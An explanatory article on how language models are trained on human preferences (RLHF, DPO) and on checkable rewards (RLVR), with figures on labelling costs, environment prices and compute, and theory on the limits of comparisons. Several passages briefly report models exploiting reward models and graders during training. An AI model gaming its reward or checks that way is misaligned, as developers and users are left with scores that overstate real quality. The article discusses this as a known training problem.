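# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how scarce human judgement limits what it changes in a language model

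## How models are trained on human preferences and on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People choose the best of two or more answers to the same request. Developers train a second model on those choices to score any answer, then train the language model to write answers that score well. OpenAI built ChatGPT this way in 2022, and developers of leading chat assistants have used the method or a descendant of it since.

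A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the human judge with a program. The program compares the final number in a mathematics answer with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and the model receives a reward if the answer passes. RLHF and RLVR are both part of post-training, which is all the training after a model has learned to predict text. Since 2025, RLVR has drawn much of the attention that RLHF once had, and many people now consider training on human preferences secondary.

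### The base model and supervised fine-tuning

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers feed it trillions of tokens (chunks of words) from web pages, books and code, and adjust it until it predicts the next token well. If a user types "Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old", the model treats the words as the start of a document. It may continue with an explanation or with a string of similar requests, since a page with one such line often has more.

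Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, reports that Meta's large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with "George W. Bush", then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. The model had already learned the fact, but not to stop after giving it.

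Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches that habit by imitation. Someone writes a good answer to the moon-landing request, and developers train the model to predict that answer token by token, as it predicted web text before. After enough examples, the model answers requests and then stops. But SFT gives the model only one answer to copy per request and doesn't show which other answers would have been worse. Lambert points out that preference training works on whole answers and includes ones to avoid.

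### Turning comparisons into a score

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026), a talk for newcomers to the field, compares two answers to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One begins "The Apollo program culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969" and goes on to spacecraft and samples. The other describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home safely. Both are accurate. Nearly anyone can tell that the second suits a six-year-old better, but hardly anyone could write a program to make that judgement. A record of which answer a person chose is a comparison, and a large collection of comparisons is preference data.

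A comparison gives only a winner and a loser. To get from there to a score, developers assume that every answer has a hidden quality, r, and that judges pick the better answer more often the wider the gap in quality. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

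The sigmoid converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the rocket answer and the Apollo answer have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. If the rocket answer leads by one point, its chance is 73%, and if it leads by three points, 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

The reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Developers usually start from the SFT model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, so the reward model begins with what the language model has learned about text. They then train it to minimise −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons. This penalty is 1.31 when the network scores the loser one point higher than the winner, which leads to a strong correction, and 0.05 when it scores the winner three points higher, which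 changes little. Adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so only differences between scores matter, and a reward of 7 on its own doesn't show whether an answer is good.

The reward model works with probabilities because judges disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found that their trained labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models were 69.6% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers whose data they had not been trained on, so the score is a rough measure of preference from the start.

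### Training against the score

The reinforcement learning itself needs no further human judgement. The language model writes an answer to the moon-landing request (one such answer is a rollout), the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely. Then the cycle repeats, over tens of thousands of requests. Developers balance the score against a second term:

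$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is the request and y is the answer. π is the probability that the model in training gives to each possible answer, and π_ref is the probability the same model gave before this stage began. 𝔼 means an average over requests and the model's own answers. KL is a standard measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The whole second term is called the KL penalty.

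Without the penalty, the model can start producing kinds of text that the reward model never learned to score accurately, so a high score may mean nothing. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that the penalty also preserves variety, since a model trained on reward alone could come to produce only a single high-scoring answer.

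This objective has an exact solution. For a given request, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for an answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales so that all the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the SFT model gives the Apollo answer 90% of the time and the rocket answer 10%, and the reward model scores the rocket answer two points higher. The rocket answer then rises to 86% with β at 0.5, 45% with β at 1, and 23% with β at 2.

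At the optimum, training reweights answers the starting model could already give, so an answer that began with zero probability stays at zero. But neural networks give almost no text a probability of exactly zero, and an exponential factor can turn a one-in-a-million answer into the usual one. The formula therefore doesn't prove that RLHF cannot teach anything new. In practice, making a rare good answer common depends on the reward model giving it a high score and the model producing it during training.

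Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around. If the best model follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the best model: it equals β times the logarithm of π*(y)/π_ref(y), plus a constant that depends only on the request. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on comparisons, by minimising

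$$-\log \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(\text{winner})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{winner})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(\text{loser})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{loser})}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. It also takes less computing time than reinforcement learning with a reward model. In *Tülu 3*, an openly documented post-training project, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) needed about 4 hours on one machine for a DPO run, against roughly 28 hours on two machines for reinforcement learning, with similar average scores. Preference tuning is the common name for RLHF, DPO and any other training on preference data.

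### Replacing the judge with a checker

RLVR keeps the objective above but replaces the reward model with a checking function. In Lambert and colleagues' version, the function gives a fixed reward, α, for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, regardless of how the model reached it. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives the example of a request for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the model's marked final answer and compares it with 77. For a request to write a Fibonacci function, the program runs the code and checks, among other things, that the tenth value is 55.

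The moon-landing request doesn't fit this scheme well because it has no answer key. A developer could add "in no more than 50 words" to the request and have a program count the words. But Lambert's two moon-landing answers are both under thirty words, so both would earn the full reward, and the model would learn nothing about how to explain the landing to a six-year-old.

RLVR has the same objective, so its solution also reweights what the starting model could already do, but developers can optimise for the reward more strongly. For their smallest model, Lambert and colleagues set α at 10 and β at 0.05, which makes the exponential factor for a correct answer e^200. At that setting, the theoretical optimum is a model that answers correctly almost every time on any question where the starting model had a realistic chance. Training is then limited by the difficulty of finding correct answers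 to reinforce, rather than by the penalty.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training in which the model wrote 16 answers to each question and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the group's average. If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward for correctness, so the model learns nothing about how to solve that question. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) therefore needs a starting model that sometimes answers correctly. Lambert notes that this kind of training seems to have become viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards.

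Models can exploit checkers too, though less easily than reward models. In Lambert and colleagues' experiments, average scores across the full set of tests fell as the model moved further from its starting point, and they saw outright over-optimisation on requests with formal constraints.

### From backflips to reasoning models

The reward model began as a way to save human time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players on tasks for which nobody could write down a reward. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having a person score everything they did was, in the paper's words, "prohibitively expensive". Christiano and colleagues instead asked people to compare clips of one or two seconds and fitted a reward model to the choices. People judged less than 1%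 of the system's behaviour, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The robot learned that backflip, a new skill, from preferences alone, so the method isn't limited to matters of taste. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019. Unlike the robot, which started with nothing, a language model has already learned most of what it ever will before this training begins.

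Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used a three-step method that became standard for the next few years. They fine-tuned a model on answers written by paid labellers (SFT), fitted a reward model to the labellers' rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to train the model against that reward model. To collect more comparisons per session, they had labellers rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. On requests from OpenAI's customers, labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, was trained with nearly the same method.

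RLVR got its name from the Tülu 3 project in November 2024, though others had trained models on correct answers before. OpenAI's o1, released in preview that September, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, showed how much this kind of training could improve reasoning. DeepSeek took a base model, skipped SFT, and rewarded it only for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, the share of problems it solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the resulting model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek used SFT and reward models again to fix these problems in the released model.

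### Three claims about preference training

The view of RLHF as a side branch rests on three claims: human judgements are scarce because people are slow and charge for their time, preference tuning changes a model's style and persona more than its capability, and developers have therefore moved most of their effort to checkable rewards.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" in August 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). He argued that it measures what looks good to raters and that a model soon learns to game it, so training has to stop early. By December 2025 he was describing reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the new major stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought RLVR gave so much capability per dollar that developers gave it computing power they had meant for base models. In *The State Of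 LLMs 2025*, Raschka expected still more focus on RLVR the following year, but noted that its main uses so far were mathematics and code.

The claim about style predates the term "RLVR". The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which format to use. Its argument was about post-training in general.

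Lambert's textbook describes preference tuning as "largely about *style*", with a smaller gain in capability, and in his March 2026 talk he put human preferences outside the industry's "central gaze". But in *Beyond “Just Style”*, he argues that how a text presents information is closely tied to the information itself, and that good RLHF also raises scores on standard tests. He adds that developers of reasoning models still use a great deal of RLHF.

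Scarce human judgement may not explain why effort shifted towards checkable answers. DeepSeek said it kept reward models out of R1's reasoning training because models learn to exploit them in long runs, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. It did not cite a shortage of human labels. Even the helpfulness comparisons for R1 came from another DeepSeek model acting as judge, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), so DeepSeek could generate more of them when needed. It still used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked the same exploitation. Whether human judgement is scarce and whether that scarcity caused the shift therefore need to be tested separately.

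### Capability, elicitation, style and persona

The claim about style depends on the difference between capability and elicitation. Capability here means what tasks a model can solve, as measured by tests with known answers. Elicitation means making a model reliably do what it could already do some of the time. The two are easy to confuse because improving either can raise a score. A model that solves a certain problem on 5% of attempts looks incapable when scored on one attempt, but it has a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. Training that raises the 5% to 80% is very useful, and it is elicitation. Researchers look for the difference with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The rise on AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% is a single-attempt figure, so it doesn't show whether training added capability or improved elicitation.

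Style is how an answer presents its content through length, tone and layout. Lambert prints two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?", one from a Tülu 3 model after SFT and one from the same model after DPO. They contain similar information, but the DPO answer is longer and uses numbered points and bold labels.

Persona is the stable character a model presents across many conversations, including its manner, stated values and typical reactions. A single kind reply to a user panicking about a presentation is a matter of style, but a model that stays kind when the user is rude, wrong or asking about tax has a persona. Because a persona includes values, changing it can be significant, and describing a change as "only style and persona" may understate it.

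Following a length instruction is hard to classify as style or capability. Ouyang and colleagues found that their preference-trained models did better than GPT-3 at obeying constraints such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." This counts as capability because a program can check the number of paragraphs, even though a shorter answer looks like a change in style. Any base model can write two paragraphs, so the gain is probably elicitation. The training method doesn't settle the classification, because scores can rise under both preference training and training on checkable answers. Half of the roughly 30,000 checkable prompts in Tülu 3 were constraints of this kind, and the largest Tülu 3 model's score on a test of them rose from 82.4 after SFT to 85.0 after DPO and 86.0 after RLVR. A workable rule is to treat shorter answers as a change in style unless the user has set a limit,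 in which case keeping to it counts as capability.

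## Published figures on the supply of human judgements and training compute

Training a language model on human preferences (RLHF) takes people's time to compare answers and computing time to generate and score rollouts. Training on checkable answers (RLVR) also takes computing time, and people have to write the tasks and the programs that check the answers. Human hours, GPU-hours for RLHF and GPU-hours for RLVR are therefore separate budgets. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.) A small computing budget for RLHF could mean either that a developer ran out of labels or that a short run was enough.

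### Comparisons collected since 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT but, to save money, usually collected only one contractor's judgement per comparison. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which gives between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed. These totals overstate the amount of human judgement because pairs from the same ranking overlap. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data.

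Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gathered about 162,000 comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer in 118,000 comparisons. In the other 44,000, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer. Good workers were scarce. When the team decided whom to keep working with, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

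Meta gathered far more a year later. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the chat model, lists 1,418,091 comparisons that Meta collected, plus about 1.5 million from public datasets. Meta had also paid people to write example answers for SFT, but it stopped at 27,540 after finding that the model's answers were often as good, and concluded that annotators' time was better spent on comparisons.

NVIDIA's open dataset from 2025 is much smaller, but each comparison took more work. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions and published 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. At least three people judged each pair and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice, so the set represents more than 120,000 judgements. Judges of science questions needed a relevant degree, and judges of code needed experience as software engineers.

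Chatbot Arena is a public website where unpaid visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that by January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users and was receiving 1,000 to 2,000 more each day. At that rate, collecting as many comparisons as Meta did would have taken two to four years.

Newer projects often mix human and automatic labels or use only automatic ones. DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs and had its own V3 model judge each pair four times. *RightDiff*, a November 2026 paper on a new kind of reward model, uses 55,000 pairs from a pool of about 109,000 public ones. One source is HelpSteer3, while another consists of computer programs with deliberately inserted bugs, so that the better version is known in advance.

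Llama 2's count is still the largest of these, more than three years later. Most of the comparisons companies buy stay private, so this doesn't show that they stopped buying them. Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data even though they had the strongest AI judges available.

### What human comparisons cost

Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his post-training course, puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000. Larger contracts vary a great deal. The vendor delivers the data in batches, and the buyer discards much of the first ones while the two sides work out what to ask for. If $500,000 bought a dataset the size of HelpSteer3, each comparison would cost about $12, or roughly $4 per judgement with three judges per comparison. This is only a rough illustration, because the amount of usable data depends on the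 expertise required and how much the buyer discards.

Scale AI, which supplied annotators for NVIDIA's previous dataset, sets pay by project, expertise and local living costs, according to the ethics statement in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which gives no figure. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork because they could pay workers there by the hour. Workers on Mechanical Turk, whom they paid per task, produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it.

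Lambert describes data vendors as short of capacity and inclined to favour famous customers with big budgets. He adds that few teams have enough staff to make full use of the data they buy, and that some of the millions of dollars developers have spent was wasted. Some of the scarcity therefore comes from buyers' limited ability to write clear instructions, check the results and use them in training.

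The market as a whole is growing quickly. The host of Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a conversation with the head of the data supplier Mercor, estimated that Mercor's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months. But Mercor sells training tasks as well as human labels, so its revenue doesn't measure how much developers spend on comparisons.

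### Scoring every DeepSeek-R1 rollout by hand

Reinforcement learning needs judgements at a rate that people would struggle to match. In the first round of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or 512 answers per step. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the second round kept most of the same settings and ran for 1,700 steps. If the batch size was also the same, the second round produced 870,400 answers that needed scores.

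If a person took five minutes per answer, scoring them all would take about 72,500 hours, or 35 years of full-time work. Five minutes is a guess, but not an excessive one. A typical HelpSteer3 judge had to read about 6,000 characters, or around 1,000 English words, before choosing an answer and explaining the choice. R1's answers could run to 32,768 tokens, which would take far longer to check. DeepSeek's earlier experiment, which used only checkable rewards, ran longer, for 10,400 steps. On the same assumptions, scoring its answers would take more than 200 years of full-time work for one person.

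A large company could supply the 35 working years of human judging that R1's reasoning training would have needed. At five minutes each, Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 would have taken 118,000 hours, or about 57 working years. The 6,400 people who worked on HelpSteer3 could finish the judging for R1 in under 12 hours each. At an assumed $20 an hour, that judging would cost $1.45 million, somewhat more than the computing for R1's reasoning training. The research group Epoch AI put the computing cost at roughly $1 million, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* (2025).

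Waiting for people to score answers would also slow training. In the first round, DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, one for each step. On that pattern, 1,700 steps need about 106 sets of answers, and people would have to score each set before the model could learn from it and write the next. If scoring each set took a day, it would delay the run by about three and a half months. A program or a reward model can score the answers much faster.

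### Errors and stale labels

Nobody needs to score R1's rollouts by hand, because a reward model can score any number of them once it exists. For each InstructGPT model, the reward model scored 256,000 answers, and the 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning stage had no human labels. OpenAI would have needed more computing time for ten times as many rollouts, but no more of its labellers' time. The 35 working years are therefore the time a reward model saves, not a measure of how many human judgements RLHF requires.

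Human judgement remains a limit because the reward model makes mistakes. Meta asked its annotators how strongly they preferred one answer to another, then tested its helpfulness reward model on pairs it hadn't seen. The model's choice matched theirs 80.7% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they thought the difference negligible or were unsure. Guessing would give 50%. Scoring more rollouts with the same reward model repeats its mistakes, and training against it for a long time leads to over-optimisation.

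Some of the mistakes come from the people making the judgements. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time. They hadn't selected workers for agreement, and they hoped that a large and varied dataset would make up for the noise. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA instead filtered for agreement. It collected three to five opinions on each pair, kept the three closest to one another, and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. This gives cleaner labels, but each label takes more human time, and the filter removes some of the questions on which people really disagree.

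Labels also go out of date, because a comparison records a choice between answers from a particular model, and training changes the answers the model gives. Meta's researchers warned that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on the new answers. They bought comparisons in weekly batches and collected new ones on the latest model before each round of tuning, through five successive versions. Anthropic did something similar on a smaller scale. About once a week for five weeks, it replaced the models that crowdworkers talked to, and it collected 22,000 comparisons in total.

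Old labels can still teach a reward model what generally makes an answer good. Meta kept public comparisons of other models' answers in its training mix because it saw no harm from them and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit. The answers in HelpSteer3 come from models that were popular in August 2024, and *RightDiff* still used them more than two years later. But a developer that relies on human labels has to keep paying for new ones to learn which of the newest model's answers people prefer. Demand for human hours therefore grows with the number of rounds, models and subjects, and hardly at all with the number of rollouts.

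### The human work behind checkable tasks

RLVR needs no human judge during training, but people prepare many of its tasks. For a sum, they need only a question and an answer. For office work or software engineering, they build an environment in which the model can act, such as a copy of a website, a spreadsheet program or a code repository, with a grader that decides whether the model succeeded. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at AI labs and environment companies and collected some of the few public prices.

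| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000; about $20,000 in rare cases |
| A simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A supply contract | often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | about 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

A task at these prices costs far more than a comparison at my rough $12.

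The two aren't equivalent, since a model can attempt a task many times and the grader can mark every attempt. But cheaper training data can't be why developers turned to RLVR for this kind of work. This doesn't apply to mathematics, where a problem with a known answer needs no simulated office.

Human attention limits supply here too. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Graders usually need many revisions before models stop exploiting them. Tasks also become less useful over time, much as comparisons do. Training needs a mix of successes and failures, so buyers want the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time at first and may discard a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

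The cost of the computing time spent on a task can justify paying a high price for the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed that a model would write 64 answers per task, each 500,000 tokens long, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per task for one training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five. All three work at Mechanize, which sells environments and so gains if labs pay more for them. They took the figure of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reported 16, which would cut the totals to $120 and $600. They also used the price customers pay for tokens, which may be well above the cost of producing them.

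Developers can avoid much of this expense by generating tasks automatically. DeepSeek used a synthetic pipeline to build more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for its V3.2 model (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). Buying 85,000 tasks at $200–2,000 each would have cost $17 million to $170 million. A smaller project, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), trained a research agent against written marking criteria for about $1,700, including $180 for calls to other AI models.

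Estimates of what the largest labs spend on environments differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's spending with coding and computer-use vendors in the tens of millions of dollars a year. Both could be right, because the first figure is a plan and the second covers only some suppliers. Even $1 billion is small beside the $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026.

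### Reinforcement learning's share of compute

RLHF initially used far less compute than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days. The figure for reinforcement learning includes some ordinary text prediction, because the team mixed in eight pretraining examples for every rollout to keep the model from losing skills.

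Reasoning training still used relatively little compute in early 2025. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI put typical reasoning training runs at 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations, while the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had taken more than 10²⁶ in total. But OpenAI used ten times as much reasoning compute for o3 as for o1, which was released four months earlier. Epoch AI's Josh You calculated that if such growth continued, reasoning training could match the total training compute of leading models as early as 2026. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm, described labs' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small. By January 2026 the labs were intensely focused on increasing it, according to the firm's writers Kourabi and Patel (2026).

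DeepSeek spent the equivalent of more than 10% of V3.2's pretraining cost on post-training, and argued that open models had fallen behind partly because their developers spent too little on this stage. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026), by other researchers, reports that a single step of reinforcement learning on V3.2 occupied 512 AI chips for about 50 minutes. At that rate, a thousand steps would take about 427,000 chip-hours, though DeepSeek's own hardware and settings may have been more efficient.

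According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the digital agency Digital Applied, Cursor disclosed that it used more compute for reinforcement learning on its coding model, Composer 1.5, than for pretraining the base model. This is a second-hand account of a specialised product, so it is weak evidence about general chat assistants.

Two releases from October 2026 show how much reinforcement learning's reported share of training compute depends on what the developer counts. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning out of a total of about 53,000. *Glasseek* (2026), which covers training a search agent, reports 1,536 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and 240 of supervised fine-tuning. Both teams started from existing models, and neither total includes the original pretraining.

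| Model | What the figure covers | Size relative to other training |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | RLHF, with some text prediction | 1.6% of GPT-3's pretraining |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Reasoning training, by Epoch AI's estimate | About 18% of the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | All post-training | More than 10% of pretraining cost |
| Indic-first model (2026) | Reinforcement learning | 1.4% of the recorded GPU-hours |
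| Glasseek (2026) | Reinforcement learning | 6.4 times the GPU-hours for SFT |

The R1 percentage compares Epoch AI's figure of $1 million with the roughly $5.5 million cost of training V3 given in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models. The rows don't form a trend because they cover different stages and the percentages are based on different totals.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute also depends on whether it is measured in operations or GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers, which uses processors less efficiently than pretraining does. For illustration, if pretraining achieves 25% of a chip's top speed and reinforcement learning 10%, a reinforcement learning stage with a tenth of pretraining's operations takes a quarter of its GPU-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of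 R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for pretraining, but for reinforcement learning they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix.

### Figures that developers do not publish

None of the recent figures separates GPU-hours for RLHF from those for RLVR at a leading lab. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, so its 10% figure covers all three along with SFT. R1 comes closest to a breakdown, with preference rewards used in 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps, or 24%. Those 400 steps also included other rewards, so 24% is an upper limit on the preference rewards' share of the steps. Their share of compute may differ, because the steps may not all have used the same amount.

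OpenAI has published the tenfold increase in training compute from o1 to o3 but no absolute amount. Epoch AI describes the public data on how reinforcement learning scales as thin. Even complete figures for a finished model's training would leave out most of the spending on research computing. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it went to testing preference training.

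Human data is even harder to trace. Lambert calls collecting this data the most opaque part of post-training, and notes that contracts often forbid buyers to release it. Developers rarely publish how many comparisons they discarded, how often they replaced old ones or what they paid per judgement. Those figures would show directly whether a shortage of human judgement is limiting RLHF.

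## Theory: what a comparison between two answers can teach

Labelling errors and a shortage of human comparisons limit RLHF. Several theoretical results suggest that even with unlimited, free and error-free comparisons, a model trained only on them could fall well short of the best one available, because a comparison records which answer is better but not by how much.

### Bits per judgement

A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both outcomes are equally likely. A comparison without ties and a pass/fail check each have two possible outcomes, so each carries at most one bit. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) points out that a check reaches that maximum only when the model passes half the time. At a 10% pass rate, it gives about 0.47 bits.

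Human error reduces the information in a comparison. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If each independently picked the better answer with the same probability, that probability was about 84%, and one choice carried roughly 0.36 bits about which answer was better. In principle, a developer could make up for this by collecting about three times as many comparisons.

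The total amounts of information aren't far apart either. DeepSeek's experiment with only checkable rewards used 5.3 million answers. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added parameters, counts these as 5.3 million bits. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 carry at most 1.4 million bits. Both totals are tiny beside pretraining, which the Oxford essay puts at about 3 bits per token over trillions of tokens. But a small amount of information can be enough. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, or at most 320,000 bits. Training about 3 million added parameters worked as well as training the whole model.

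A checker has one advantage over a reward model. It provides new information about correctness with every rollout, while a reward model only reapplies what it has already learned. Unlimited comparisons would remove this advantage. With a KL penalty, both methods reweight answers the starting model can already produce, so the optimum formula doesn't distinguish them.

The kind of information a training signal carries may matter more than the number of bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, argues that most of the information in pretraining has little to do with whether an answer succeeds, while a reward carries information only about success. In support, it notes that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal at every token.

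Checks differ from comparisons for the same reason. A pass on one question counts as much as a pass on another, so a developer can add up passes to get a success rate. But a comparison between safe and dangerous medical advice adds one win to the data, and so does a comparison between two wordings of a birthday greeting, even though the medical choice matters much more.

### Skills as candidates, queries as voters

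Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, worked out how much this missing information can reduce a model's performance. They treat a language model as a set of skills learned in pretraining, such as answering directly or rechecking each step, plus a routing rule for choosing which one to use for each query. The model first turns the query into an internal representation, then uses that representation to pick a skill. Post-training can change both steps but not the skills. Since there are far more possible queries than representations, the model has to treat many different queries alike.

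In this theory, the judge is perfect and will compare any two skills on any query as often as the developer likes. Training can still go wrong. Suppose the model cannot tell three queries apart and must use one strategy for all of them. The values below are one numerical case of an example in the paper.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
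| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 3 |

The Borda score comes from an 18th-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival it beats on each ballot. Here each query is a ballot. A beats both rivals on queries 1 and 3, so it gets four points. C comes second every time and gets three. The Borda rule therefore picks A, although C has the highest total value.

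RLHF follows the same rule under ideal conditions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons ranks options in the same order as their Borda scores. A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, gives a short proof. At the end of training, no small change to an answer's score can reduce the penalty any further. That is true only when the answer's actual average win rate equals the one the model predicts:

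$$\text{average win rate of } y = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\text{sigmoid}\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

Here z is a randomly drawn rival answer. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so an answer that wins more often on average must have a higher reward. The proof assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues focused mainly on differences between people. They imagined a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. A minority of customers badly need that information, but answers that leave it out win more comparisons because the majority mildly prefers them. Zhao and colleagues replace the different people with different queries, so the loss can occur even with a single, perfectly consistent judge.

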